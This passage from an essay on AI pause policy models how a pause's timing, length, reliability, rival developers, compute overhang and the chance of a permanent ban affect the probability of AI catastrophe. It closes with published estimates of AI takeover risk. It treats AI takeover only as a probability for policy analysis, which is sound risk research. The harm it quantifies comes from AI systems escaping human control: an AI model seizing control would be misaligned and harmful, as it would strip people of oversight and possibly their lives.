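The trade-off is the same as in Binder's formula, where waiting is worthwhile if safety progress multiplied by the remaining risk exceeds the danger of waiting. Binder's model included a constant danger from pandemics and wars, but here the danger comes from AI, so it grows as the frontier advances.

At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.0861, which is the 8.3 percent a month that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's 75 and 40 percent judgments. The hazard still ahead is 1.386, the equivalent of a 75 percent probability. The value of a month is

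0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

The saving is about 50 times the exposure. The first month of a pause lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points.

A 12-month pause is worth less than 12 times 0.117, because each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. Learning also makes the current model safer, which reduces the exposure. The hazard removed and the exposure both shrink by the factor e^(−m) each month, so the twelve monthly values add up to 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability falls from 75 to 40 percent, which is the result Gan chose m to produce.

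The saving and the exposure shrink together, so the value of each month gets smaller during a pause but never changes sign. A pause that lowers the AI risk in its first month therefore keeps lowering it for as long as the pause lasts. In this example the risk can't fall below about 2.7 percent, because the AI models in use would contribute that much over a very long pause. Any reason to end the pause before the risk gets close to that level has to come from outside this calculation, such as the deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

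### How the starting risk changes the benefit

The 75 percent risk is high. Gan points out that other estimates are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. We can adapt the scenario to any starting risk by multiplying every hazard in it by the same number.

A 25 percent risk, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.288. If safety research works as well as before, a 12-month pause multiplies this by the same factor, 0.511/1.386 or 0.368. That leaves a hazard of 0.106, or a probability of 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting risks and for Gan's two other kinds of pause, in which learning runs at half or 2.16 times its usual speed.

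| Risk without a pause | After a year with the usual safety research | Points saved | After a year with all computing power serving customers | After a year with freed computing power used for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67% | 28 | 84% | 29% |
| 75% | 40% | 35 | 57% | 15% |
| 50% | 23% | 27 | 35% | 8% |
| 25% | 10% | 15 | 16% | 3% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
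| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The same pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points when the starting risk is 75 percent, but by 15 points at 25 percent, 6 at 10 percent and 3 at 5 percent. However, it removes a larger share of the risk when the starting risk is lower, almost two-thirds at 5 percent compared with just under half at 75 percent.

The table can be checked against Gan's appendix, where he reran the scenario at starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, with the pause cutting the hazard in the same proportion as at 75 percent. For each starting risk, he lists a monthly hazard limit rather than the risk remaining after the pause. The limit falls from 0.0492 at 75 percent to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. Apart from rounding, these limits shrink by the same factors as the cumulative hazards underlying the table.

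The reduction in risk peaks at about 35 percentage points when the starting risk is near 80 percent, then declines. At a starting risk of 95 percent, the hazard is so high that removing 63 percent of it still leaves catastrophe more likely than not. Someone who believes the risk is that high should conclude that pausing is worthwhile but a year is too short.

Diminishing returns also appear sooner when the starting risk is low. With a starting risk of 75 percent, the first six months of the pause reduce the risk by 18 percentage points and the next six reduce it by 17. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the reductions are 3.8 and 2.4 points.

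Some of this benefit is available without delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, and leaves capability research alone. It lowers a 75 percent risk to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. For the same loss to customers, the best policy he tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If a government could get companies to move computing power this way, it should count as a benefit of a pause only the reduction in risk beyond what that move achieves.

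The starting risk has no effect on whether a pause lowers the AI risk. Multiplying every hazard by the same number scales mA and w equally, so if their difference is positive at a starting risk of 75 percent, it is also positive at 1 percent. The level of risk still matters because the other losses from a delay don't shrink with it.

The middle estimate of those losses made a year's delay as bad for people alive today as losing 0.38 percent of the value of a successful launch. That is about 0.03 percent a month, so a pause should end when the benefit of another month drops to that level. At Gan's rate of safety progress, this takes almost six years if the starting risk is 75 percent, a little over three years if it is 10 percent and about 11 months if it is 1 percent. With the high estimate of the losses, a 1 percent risk doesn't justify any pause. These figures assume that people alive today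 would lose everything they stood to gain if control were lost. They also assume that researchers keep up the same rate of progress for years, which is doubtful for the longer pauses.

The danger from existing models is also lower when the starting risk is lower. It is equivalent to 2.8 percent a year at the beginning of the 75 percent scenario, but about 0.1 percent a year in the 5 percent scenario, which is close to Ord's estimate for all existential dangers other than AI. A calculation for a low starting risk therefore can't omit pandemics and war by assuming that AI is the bigger threat during the pause.

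### Why a late pause can add risk

The value of a month-long pause falls as the takeoff proceeds. The table applies Gan's formula to five dates in the 75 percent scenario, with safety research receiving its usual share of computing power. The last column gives the minimum share of later hazard that a year of safety work would have to remove for a short pause to lower the risk.

| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month | Safety progress needed per year |
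|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 2% |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 5% |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 16% |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 44% |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 96% |

The value of a pause reaches zero at month 15.9. After that, a pause raises the total risk, because the current model is too dangerous and too little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make up for it. If the freed computing power goes to safety research, a pause still lowers the risk until month 16.7. If it all goes to customers, a pause lowers the risk only until month 14.8.

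The last column doesn't depend on the starting risk, so people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still use it. If a year of safety work removes 10 percent of the later hazard, a pause has to start by about month 10 to reduce the AI risk. If it removes only 1 percent, even a pause on the first day slightly increases the risk.

The case against a late pause rests partly on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does. He suggests that an AI better than top experts, if people still controlled it, could help make its successors safe, but that may be too hopeful. One version in his appendix spreads the same 75 percent risk over a longer period. The final model stays in use and remains dangerous, and the danger falls only as safety knowledge grows, so knowledge gained late still protects people after the takeoff. Applying the formula to that version gives a one-month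 pause at month 17 a value of about +0.08 instead of −0.126, and the value stays positive until the takeoff ends.

Gan also assumes that a company keeps using its strongest model during the pause. If a company pausing in month 17 went back to the model it had in month 12, the hazard of standing still would drop from 0.183 to about 0.011, and a month of pause would be worth about +0.045. This estimate assumes that researchers learn just as fast without the stronger model in general use, and that nobody steals it or puts it back into use. Even so, a late pause looks much better if it takes the newest models out of service than if it only stops the development of new ones.

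### When a later start is better

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time for a pause is the very beginning of the takeoff, because any development before the pause lacks the extra protection. This outweighs two reasons to start later, which are that research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades.

Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. In some versions, a month of research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. In others, half of the knowledge from the start is no longer useful by the end. Without the pause, the risk is 75 percent in every version.

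| Safety research by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk after starting at once | Risk after the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

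Rising productivity alone doesn't change the best time to start a pause, and fading knowledge alone moves it by only two months, for a gain of 0.03 points. A long wait is worthwhile only when both are present. By month 9.2, the frontier has covered about 18 percent of its range and about 6 percent of the hazard has passed, so the lab has given up little protection by waiting. A pause started then leaves later models with about 39 percent more useful knowledge than the same pause at the beginning.

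Choosing the better date still gains only three points, while losing half the early knowledge takes away about 15. Governments and companies should therefore worry more about whether the lessons from today's models will last than about choosing the best month. Timing matters more in a slower takeoff of 36 months. If research becomes more productive and knowledge also fades, the best start moves to month 26, and waiting until then saves six more points than starting at once.

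These results partly reconcile Gan with Bostrom, who recommends pausing late. A late pause is best if no earlier model is dangerous and research speeds up as much as he expects once the final system exists. If models become dangerous well before the final system, faster research alone may not be enough to make a late pause best.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Slowing down can raise the risk if researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, because the world then spends longer exposed to the danger at each level of capability.

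Gan considers a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, leaving 7.7 percent for capability research instead of the usual 50. At a given level of capability and available computing power, this makes research about 2.5 times slower. The takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research is worthless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent, the same rule would add about 1.6 points.

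The increase is modest because most of the extra time comes early, when models are weak. A rule that makes companies do their AI research with older models does more harm, because it slows the last and most dangerous part of the takeoff the most. If safety research is worthless, this rule raises the risk by 16.8 points, while a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety without slowing anything has no effect. An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points in the same case, but only because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab passes through the later levels faster.

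The minimum shares can backfire even if safety research does some good. At a hundredth of Gan's rate, or about 1 percent a year, they raise a 75 percent risk by 4.6 percentage points. At a quarter of his rate, or about 23 percent a year, they lower it by 15 points. In his equations, they begin to help at roughly 7 percent a year. That threshold is below the working middle value of 10 percent but well inside the plausible range, so the possibility that this kind of slowdown does harm should be taken seriously. A pause at the start of the takeoff needs a rate of only about 2 percent a year to help.

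### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the argument about time spent at each level to all technology and to the whole future. They define catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.2 percent danger each year, taking 50 years to do so adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard. Moving twice as fast takes 25 years and adds 0.05. Faster progress may therefore lower the total danger even if it raises the danger in the near future by bringing riskier technology sooner.

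Pausing forever is the worst choice in this model, because a constant danger eventually makes catastrophe certain. People can have a long future only if the danger declines toward zero.

Growing wealth is one reason to expect danger to decline eventually, because richer people give up more consumption for safety. Danger then rises at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution have done. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this pattern makes long-term survival possible only if the curvature of utility is above 1.

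A short delay lowers the chance of long-term survival only slightly. In their simulation, the danger is 0.1 percent a year today and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Standing still for ten years would lower it by about as much, and a one-year pause would lower it by less than 0.1 points. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause saves 6 points at a starting risk of 10 percent. Their argument is therefore strong against a permanent halt, but weak against a short pause that saves even a fraction of those 6 points.

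It also requires that faster progress speed up everything that affects the danger, including safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of technological progress, and where the danger at any time is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, because the total danger then stays finite, but catastrophe is certain if technology grows faster.

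A pause in frontier AI resembles this counterexample, because safety researchers keep learning while capability stays the same. The term mA represents that learning in Gan's formula, and the basic model of technology and danger leaves it out. The resemblance is weaker if safety researchers need stronger models to make progress, since slowing capability then slows safety too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves support targeted measures against risk that do little harm to technological progress in general. A pause that affected only the most capable AI models might qualify, although it would hold back medicine and other fields that use those models.

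Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes good policy. If governments ignore the danger as they get richer, growth no longer improves safety, and faster progress may bring more dangerous technology without more protection against it. They argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to reverse their conclusion. But if takeoff lasts 18 months, a failure of only a few years would be long enough to do so.

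In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. They find that getting richer conflicts with staying safe only above that rate. The safest rate can still be lower than the current one, so a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is wrong to infer from the paper that slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. Frontier AI may be advancing faster than is safe even if technology as a whole is advancing too slowly.

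The effect of slowing down also depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Gan assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to the pace of development, so speed doesn't change the total step hazard. If developers who move twice as fast also have less time to notice problems, the danger per month might quadruple instead of doubling, and the total step hazard would then double. In that case, slowing to half speed would halve the step hazard and double the state hazard. If the two were equal at first, the combined risk would still rise by a quarter if nobody learned anything. But if state hazard made up less than a third of the combined risk, halving the speed would lower that risk even with no safety research.

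## Allowing for rivals, a fast restart and a pause that never ends

The calculations so far assume that a pause stops frontier development wherever it matters, that researchers use the time, and that development resumes at the right moment. Real pauses can fail, and a failed pause can leave the world in more danger than no pause would.

### How reliable a pause has to be

Let q be the chance that a pause works, s the percentage points of risk it then saves, b the points it adds if it backfires, and c the cost of the delay, expressed in the same points. People bear the cost of the delay whether or not the pause works, so a pause is worthwhile if

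q·s > (1 − q)·b + c.

Solving for q gives the lowest acceptable chance of success:

q = (b + c) / (s + b).

Suppose that a backfire adds 5 points of risk and that the delay does harm equal to 0.75 points, which counts every death in a year as caused by the pause. A pause that would cut risk by 35 points if it worked then needs only a 14 percent chance of working to break even (5.75 / 40). One that would cut risk by 6 points needs a 52 percent chance (5.75 / 11). The table repeats the calculation for the year-long pause in Gan's hazard model, with the usual amount of safety research.

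| Risk without a pause | Points saved if the pause works | Chance of success needed if failure adds 5 points | Chance needed if failure does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 14% | 2% |
| 50% | 27 | 18% | 3% |
| 25% | 15 | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 6 | 52% | 13% |
| 5% | 3 | 72% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.6 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

A higher risk therefore justifies a less reliable pause, provided that the harm from a backfire doesn't rise with the risk, as it sometimes does. For example, the minimum shares of computing power that raised a 75 percent risk by 5.4 points when safety research was worthless would raise a 10 percent risk by about 1.6 points. With b at 1.6, a pause at a 10 percent risk needs a 31 percent chance of working instead of 52 percent.

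If the risk is already 75 percent, a pause that backfires can add at most 25 points, and even then a 43 percent chance of success would be enough to justify pausing. A 10 percent risk could rise by as much as 90 points, so people who think AI is fairly safe have more reason to worry about a pause creating new dangers.

The loss from the delay affects the requirement much less than the possible harm does. Replacing 0.75 with the middle estimate of 0.38 lowers the requirement only from 52 percent to 49 percent.

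Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some would only waste the pause, as when badly designed rules keep companies busy with paperwork without reducing the real risk. Others would add danger. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military programs, accusations of cheating could start a conflict between countries, and enforcement could require a system of control that makes society more totalitarian.

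A failed pause can also make later ones less likely. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. Bostrom grants that even an unsuccessful campaign might help, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

### How much time a lead gives

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted development. It expects catching up to take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and a US halt would soon leave China with less to copy.

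*Agreements Have a Clock* turns this into a formula. A follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

A six-month lead gives 12 months of room only if u is about 3.9, which means copying must account for 80 percent of the follower's progress. The required share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. These shares are derived from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured the actual share. If a rival six months behind kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months, halfway through a year-long pause.

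Better security gives the leader more time. In the same model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so in a race China might get superhuman AI soon after the US does. Pausing while improving security could even leave the US with a larger lead.

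The length of a pause also depends on who imposes it, and Bostrom compares three cases.

- **A leader using up its lead.** A developer that is ahead can spend some of its advantage on extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it is short, since the leading company, whichever it is, is only a few months ahead.
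- **A national moratorium.** This can last longer, but it brings bureaucracy and may push AI work toward the military. He thinks it is more likely to last too long if a popular movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
- **An international ban.** With good inspections, a ban can stop military programs as well as civilian ones. It is also the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue development elsewhere. With poor inspections, development continues in the least cooperative countries and in secret programs.

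Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement for a close race. The US and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it can without losing. This fallback limits the harm if China refuses to cooperate, but it also gives negotiators about a year at most, which is little time to reach a verifiable agreement.

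### When the rival keeps going

A rival that doesn't pause can itself cause a catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a rival that starts six months behind and whose safety knowledge grows at half the leader's usual speed. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps through some defensive intervention. If it can't, the other country's takeoff remains dangerous until it is complete too.

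| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and moves research computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader does more safety research at customers' expense, without slowing | 57% | 99% |
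| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader obeys a monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

The leader's safety-focused pause lowers the risk by 51 points in the first column but only 5 in the second. With the same b and c as before, the chance of success the pause needs rises from 10 to 58 percent. I find the second column's assumption easier to believe, since the first requires the winner to control or disable a rival's AI program very quickly. But the second column also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader's safety research. If the rival adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the pause lowers the risk from 94 to 47 percent even when both takeoffs run to the end. A country that pauses alone should therefore publish as much of its safety research as it can without helping others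 build stronger models.

The cap and the restriction to older models lower the leader's risk when there is no rival, but with the rival included here, they raise total risk. Both slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, so the rival draws close when the leader's models are most dangerous, and two very risky programs run at once.

Slowing down more isn't always safer either. Suppose the leader devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, keeps safety research at its usual level, and ends the danger if it finishes first. The total risk is lowest, at 57 percent, when that share is 2.5 percent. At 0.85 percent, the smallest share that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes, the risk is 72 percent, of which 59 percentage points come from the rival.

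### Promising both a low risk and a short delay

A government worried about a rival might want to promise that the danger in any month will stay below a cap and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise has to cover every level because the rival could overtake the government at any of them.

Gan tests whether a government can keep both promises when it doesn't know how productive safety research is. He caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. If researchers had no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. They would have to halve the hazard almost six times to get it below the cap. At his fitted rate of learning, this would take at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power went to safety.

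The takeoff can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

Reaching 0.57 may not be enough, because some computing power has to go to building the stronger models. Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The lab first spends a year on safety research alone, while its total computing power quadruples. It then follows its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. At 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk. The policy is hard to imagine in practice, because customers receive no AI services for the whole 30 months. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

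At 0.57 of the fitted productivity, a year of safety work at the usual effort removes about 45 percent of the later hazard, and at 0.69 it removes about 51 percent. Both percentages are far above the working middle value of 10 percent, at which a government would have to accept a looser cap or a longer delay.

Gan's two thresholds are the same at any starting risk if the cap falls in proportion to the risk. A fixed cap is much easier to keep when the starting risk is low. If the cap stays at 0.0492 and the starting risk is 10 percent instead of 75, the productivity needed drops to about 0.21, or 19 percent a year.

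### Whether rivals would slow down too

Competing developers have a reason to go faster than is good for them as a group, because each one gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. Three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research would stretch it to 69 months.

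The level of risk affects whether rivals are willing to restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each race, slow down or pause while safety advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own behavior. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

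Two equally advanced firms do better by pacing forever than by racing forever only if the hazard from racing is at least as large as the extra growth in profits, which explains the low-risk case. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year when both race and by 4 percent when both keep to the speed of safety progress, the hazard has to be at least 6 percent a year. In the intermediate range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so an agreement could lead both to pace.

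Higher risk can thus increase both the benefit of a pause and the chance that it works. But the firms in this model know the level of risk and agree on it, while real developers disagree widely. Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide their latest AI models, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a joint pause by two countries also becomes harder to maintain over time. Their computing power keeps growing, so a secret program would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 if it started two years later. Inspections must become more frequent as the time to respond shrinks. In the main example, both countries would accept the cost of inspections only until month 18.9. Halving that cost would extend the limit to month 31.8, while committing both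 sides to the same safety research would instead extend it to month 25.5.

In this game, a higher risk doesn't always make an agreement easier. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. If the risk is 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race too, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they almost immediately become unwilling to pay for inspections. The inspection costs and the value each country places on control are invented, so the exact dates mean little.

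### A fast restart

Computing power that builds up during a pause can also make the restart faster. In Gan's scenario, it doubles every six months, so a lab that stops for a year resumes with four times as much. At a given level of capability, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of that research. This buildup is called a compute overhang, and some fear it would cause an abrupt and dangerous jump when the pause ends.

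Better algorithms could also accumulate during the pause. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and no government could control it.

Gan finds that a faster restart can lower the risk, even if safety research is worthless. In his example, a 12-month pause at the beginning of the takeoff keeps the first model in use for an extra year, which adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to the cumulative hazard. After the restart, development takes about 11 months instead of 18. The lab therefore spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from the cumulative hazard. Step hazard doesn't change, so the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75 to about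 70 percent.

The takeoff also ends only about five months late, so the most capable AI is delayed by less than the length of the pause. This reduces the loss from delayed cures.

A later pause gains about as much from the faster restart as an earlier one, but it keeps a more dangerous model in use while the lab waits. If safety research is worthless, the two effects cancel when the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

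All of this depends on Gan's assumption that speed doesn't change the total step hazard. If doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each step, the faster restart would add about 0.29 to the total step hazard in his scenario. The early pause would then raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent instead of lowering it. Nobody has evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth, and the less favorable one seems at least as plausible to me.

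Useful safety research matters more than either effect. A year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety, leaves a 15 percent risk if the lab then returns to its original pace. The risk is 20 percent if a similar pause starts six weeks later and the lab puts its usual share of the larger computing supply into capability research as soon as it restarts. The fast restart probably accounts for most of that difference. Even so, the pause lowers the risk by 55 percentage points.

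A government that is still in control when the pause ends can prevent the jump by limiting the share of computing power that labs may use for capability research. A limit of one-eighth is enough to match the original pace after a year. The limit has to stay in force for the rest of the takeoff, and it wouldn't last if the pause ended because an international agreement collapsed.

The AI Futures Project considers this a bigger danger for international agreements than for domestic rules, because the agreements can last longer and leave more computing power unused for capability research. Its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction," under which countries could destroy each other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. The overhang could be smaller than in Gan's scenario. He assumes computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but investors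 might build fewer data centers if a pause lowered their expected profits.

### A pause that never ends

Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

One reason a pause might never end is that people put off unpleasant things when the moment comes, as a swimmer may hesitate at the edge of cold water. Leaders might sincerely plan to launch superintelligence in five years, then lose their nerve when the date arrives and set a later one.

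A pause might also never end even if leaders are consistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, new leaders with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them.

For people alive today, a permanent halt would be almost as bad as a catastrophe in Bostrom's basic model. They would live another 40 years on average instead of 1,400, which is worth about 3 points on a scale where a successful launch is worth 100. A pause with a chance z of never ending is therefore worthwhile if

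(1 − z) × (100 − risk after the pause) + 3z − c > 100 − risk without the pause.

At a starting risk of 75 percent, launching without a pause is worth 25 points. A year-long pause that cuts the risk to 40 percent raises this to 60 points if the pause ends, but lowers it to 3 if the pause never does. With c at 0.75, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance that it never ends is below 60 percent.

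| Risk without a pause | Risk after a year's pause | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 23% | 35% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | none |

The fear of a permanent ban is a serious objection to pausing when AI risk is low, but it weakens as the risk rises. At a 5 percent risk, a one-in-forty chance that the pause never ends is enough to cancel its benefit.

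Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would use different numbers. A permanent halt wouldn't kill anyone by itself, but it would leave humanity to face pandemics, war and other dangers without superintelligence. How bad that is depends on whether people could reduce those dangers in other ways.

There are several reasons to think a permanent pause is less likely. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries mainly about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. His argument about successive leaders doesn't lead to endless delay in his own basic model either. If the people in charge always have a 0.2 percent chance of dying each year and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk annually, the basic formula implies that they should launch once the risk falls to 1.2 percent, which takes about 35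 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If safety work stopped making progress, waiting would no longer make the launch safer, and they should launch at once at any risk below about 64 percent.

The fear of a permanent ban also conflicts with the fear of a collapse, because an agreement that fails after 19 months, as in the game between two countries, can't last forever. A ban could stay in place for generations if inspections were strict enough to stop every secret program. Critics may fairly raise both dangers, but they shouldn't assign a high probability to both for the same agreement.

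An expiry date helps with each of these problems. Under the *AI 2040* plan, development pauses in 2035 and restarts in 2040. Governments would have to agree to extend the pause, whereas an open-ended ban continues unless they agree to lift it. A fixed end also makes cheating less attractive in the last months, because a secret program has too little time to catch up before everyone restarts. But the date may arrive before safety researchers are ready, so the agreement should specify what evidence would justify an extension and how long it could last.

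## Applying the calculation when risk estimates disagree

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes the low end to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the high end to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates in between refer to different events and periods, so they need converting before anyone can use them to judge a pause.

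### Published estimates

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the largest such survey with published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three versions of the survey's question about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control AI, and the third about the next 100 years only. The median answers were between 5 and 10 percent. Depending on the version, 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave a figure above 10 percent.

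*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the general version, based on 1,321 answers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still describes those results as forthcoming.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey about a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI experts estimated its chance in May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI comes to match or surpass the best humans, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

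People who work on these dangers give higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey taken before a meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. One critic objected that the organizers had invited mostly people who already shared a certain outlook.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Common Dreams reports that he means within the next decade and considers the risk from present models low. A research scientist at Google DeepMind also estimated the chance of extinction to be at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving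 systems despite safety risk*.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a November 2026 lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems run the world and nobody can stop them. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

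In the AI Futures Project's example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible takeover. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom.

### Making the estimates comparable

For people alive today, the calculation uses the expected share of lives lost, so a chance of takeover has to be converted first. One safety researcher guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, which turns a 75 percent chance of takeover into an expected loss of about 38 percent. Since the survivors would probably lose a lot too, the right input is between 38 and 75 percent. The range is proportionally wider for the 2026 expert survey, which counts any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe. Its 10 percent chance of catastrophe could mean an expected loss of anywhere from 1 to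 10 percent.

The launch formulas also use the risk *given* that someone launches superintelligence. A forecast for a fixed period is lower because superintelligence might not arrive within that period. If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance of a takeover within three years therefore implies a risk of at least 50 percent at launch.

In his interview, he gives a roughly one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Dividing the 10 percent takeover risk by one third gives 30 percent, which understates the launch risk because only the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down.

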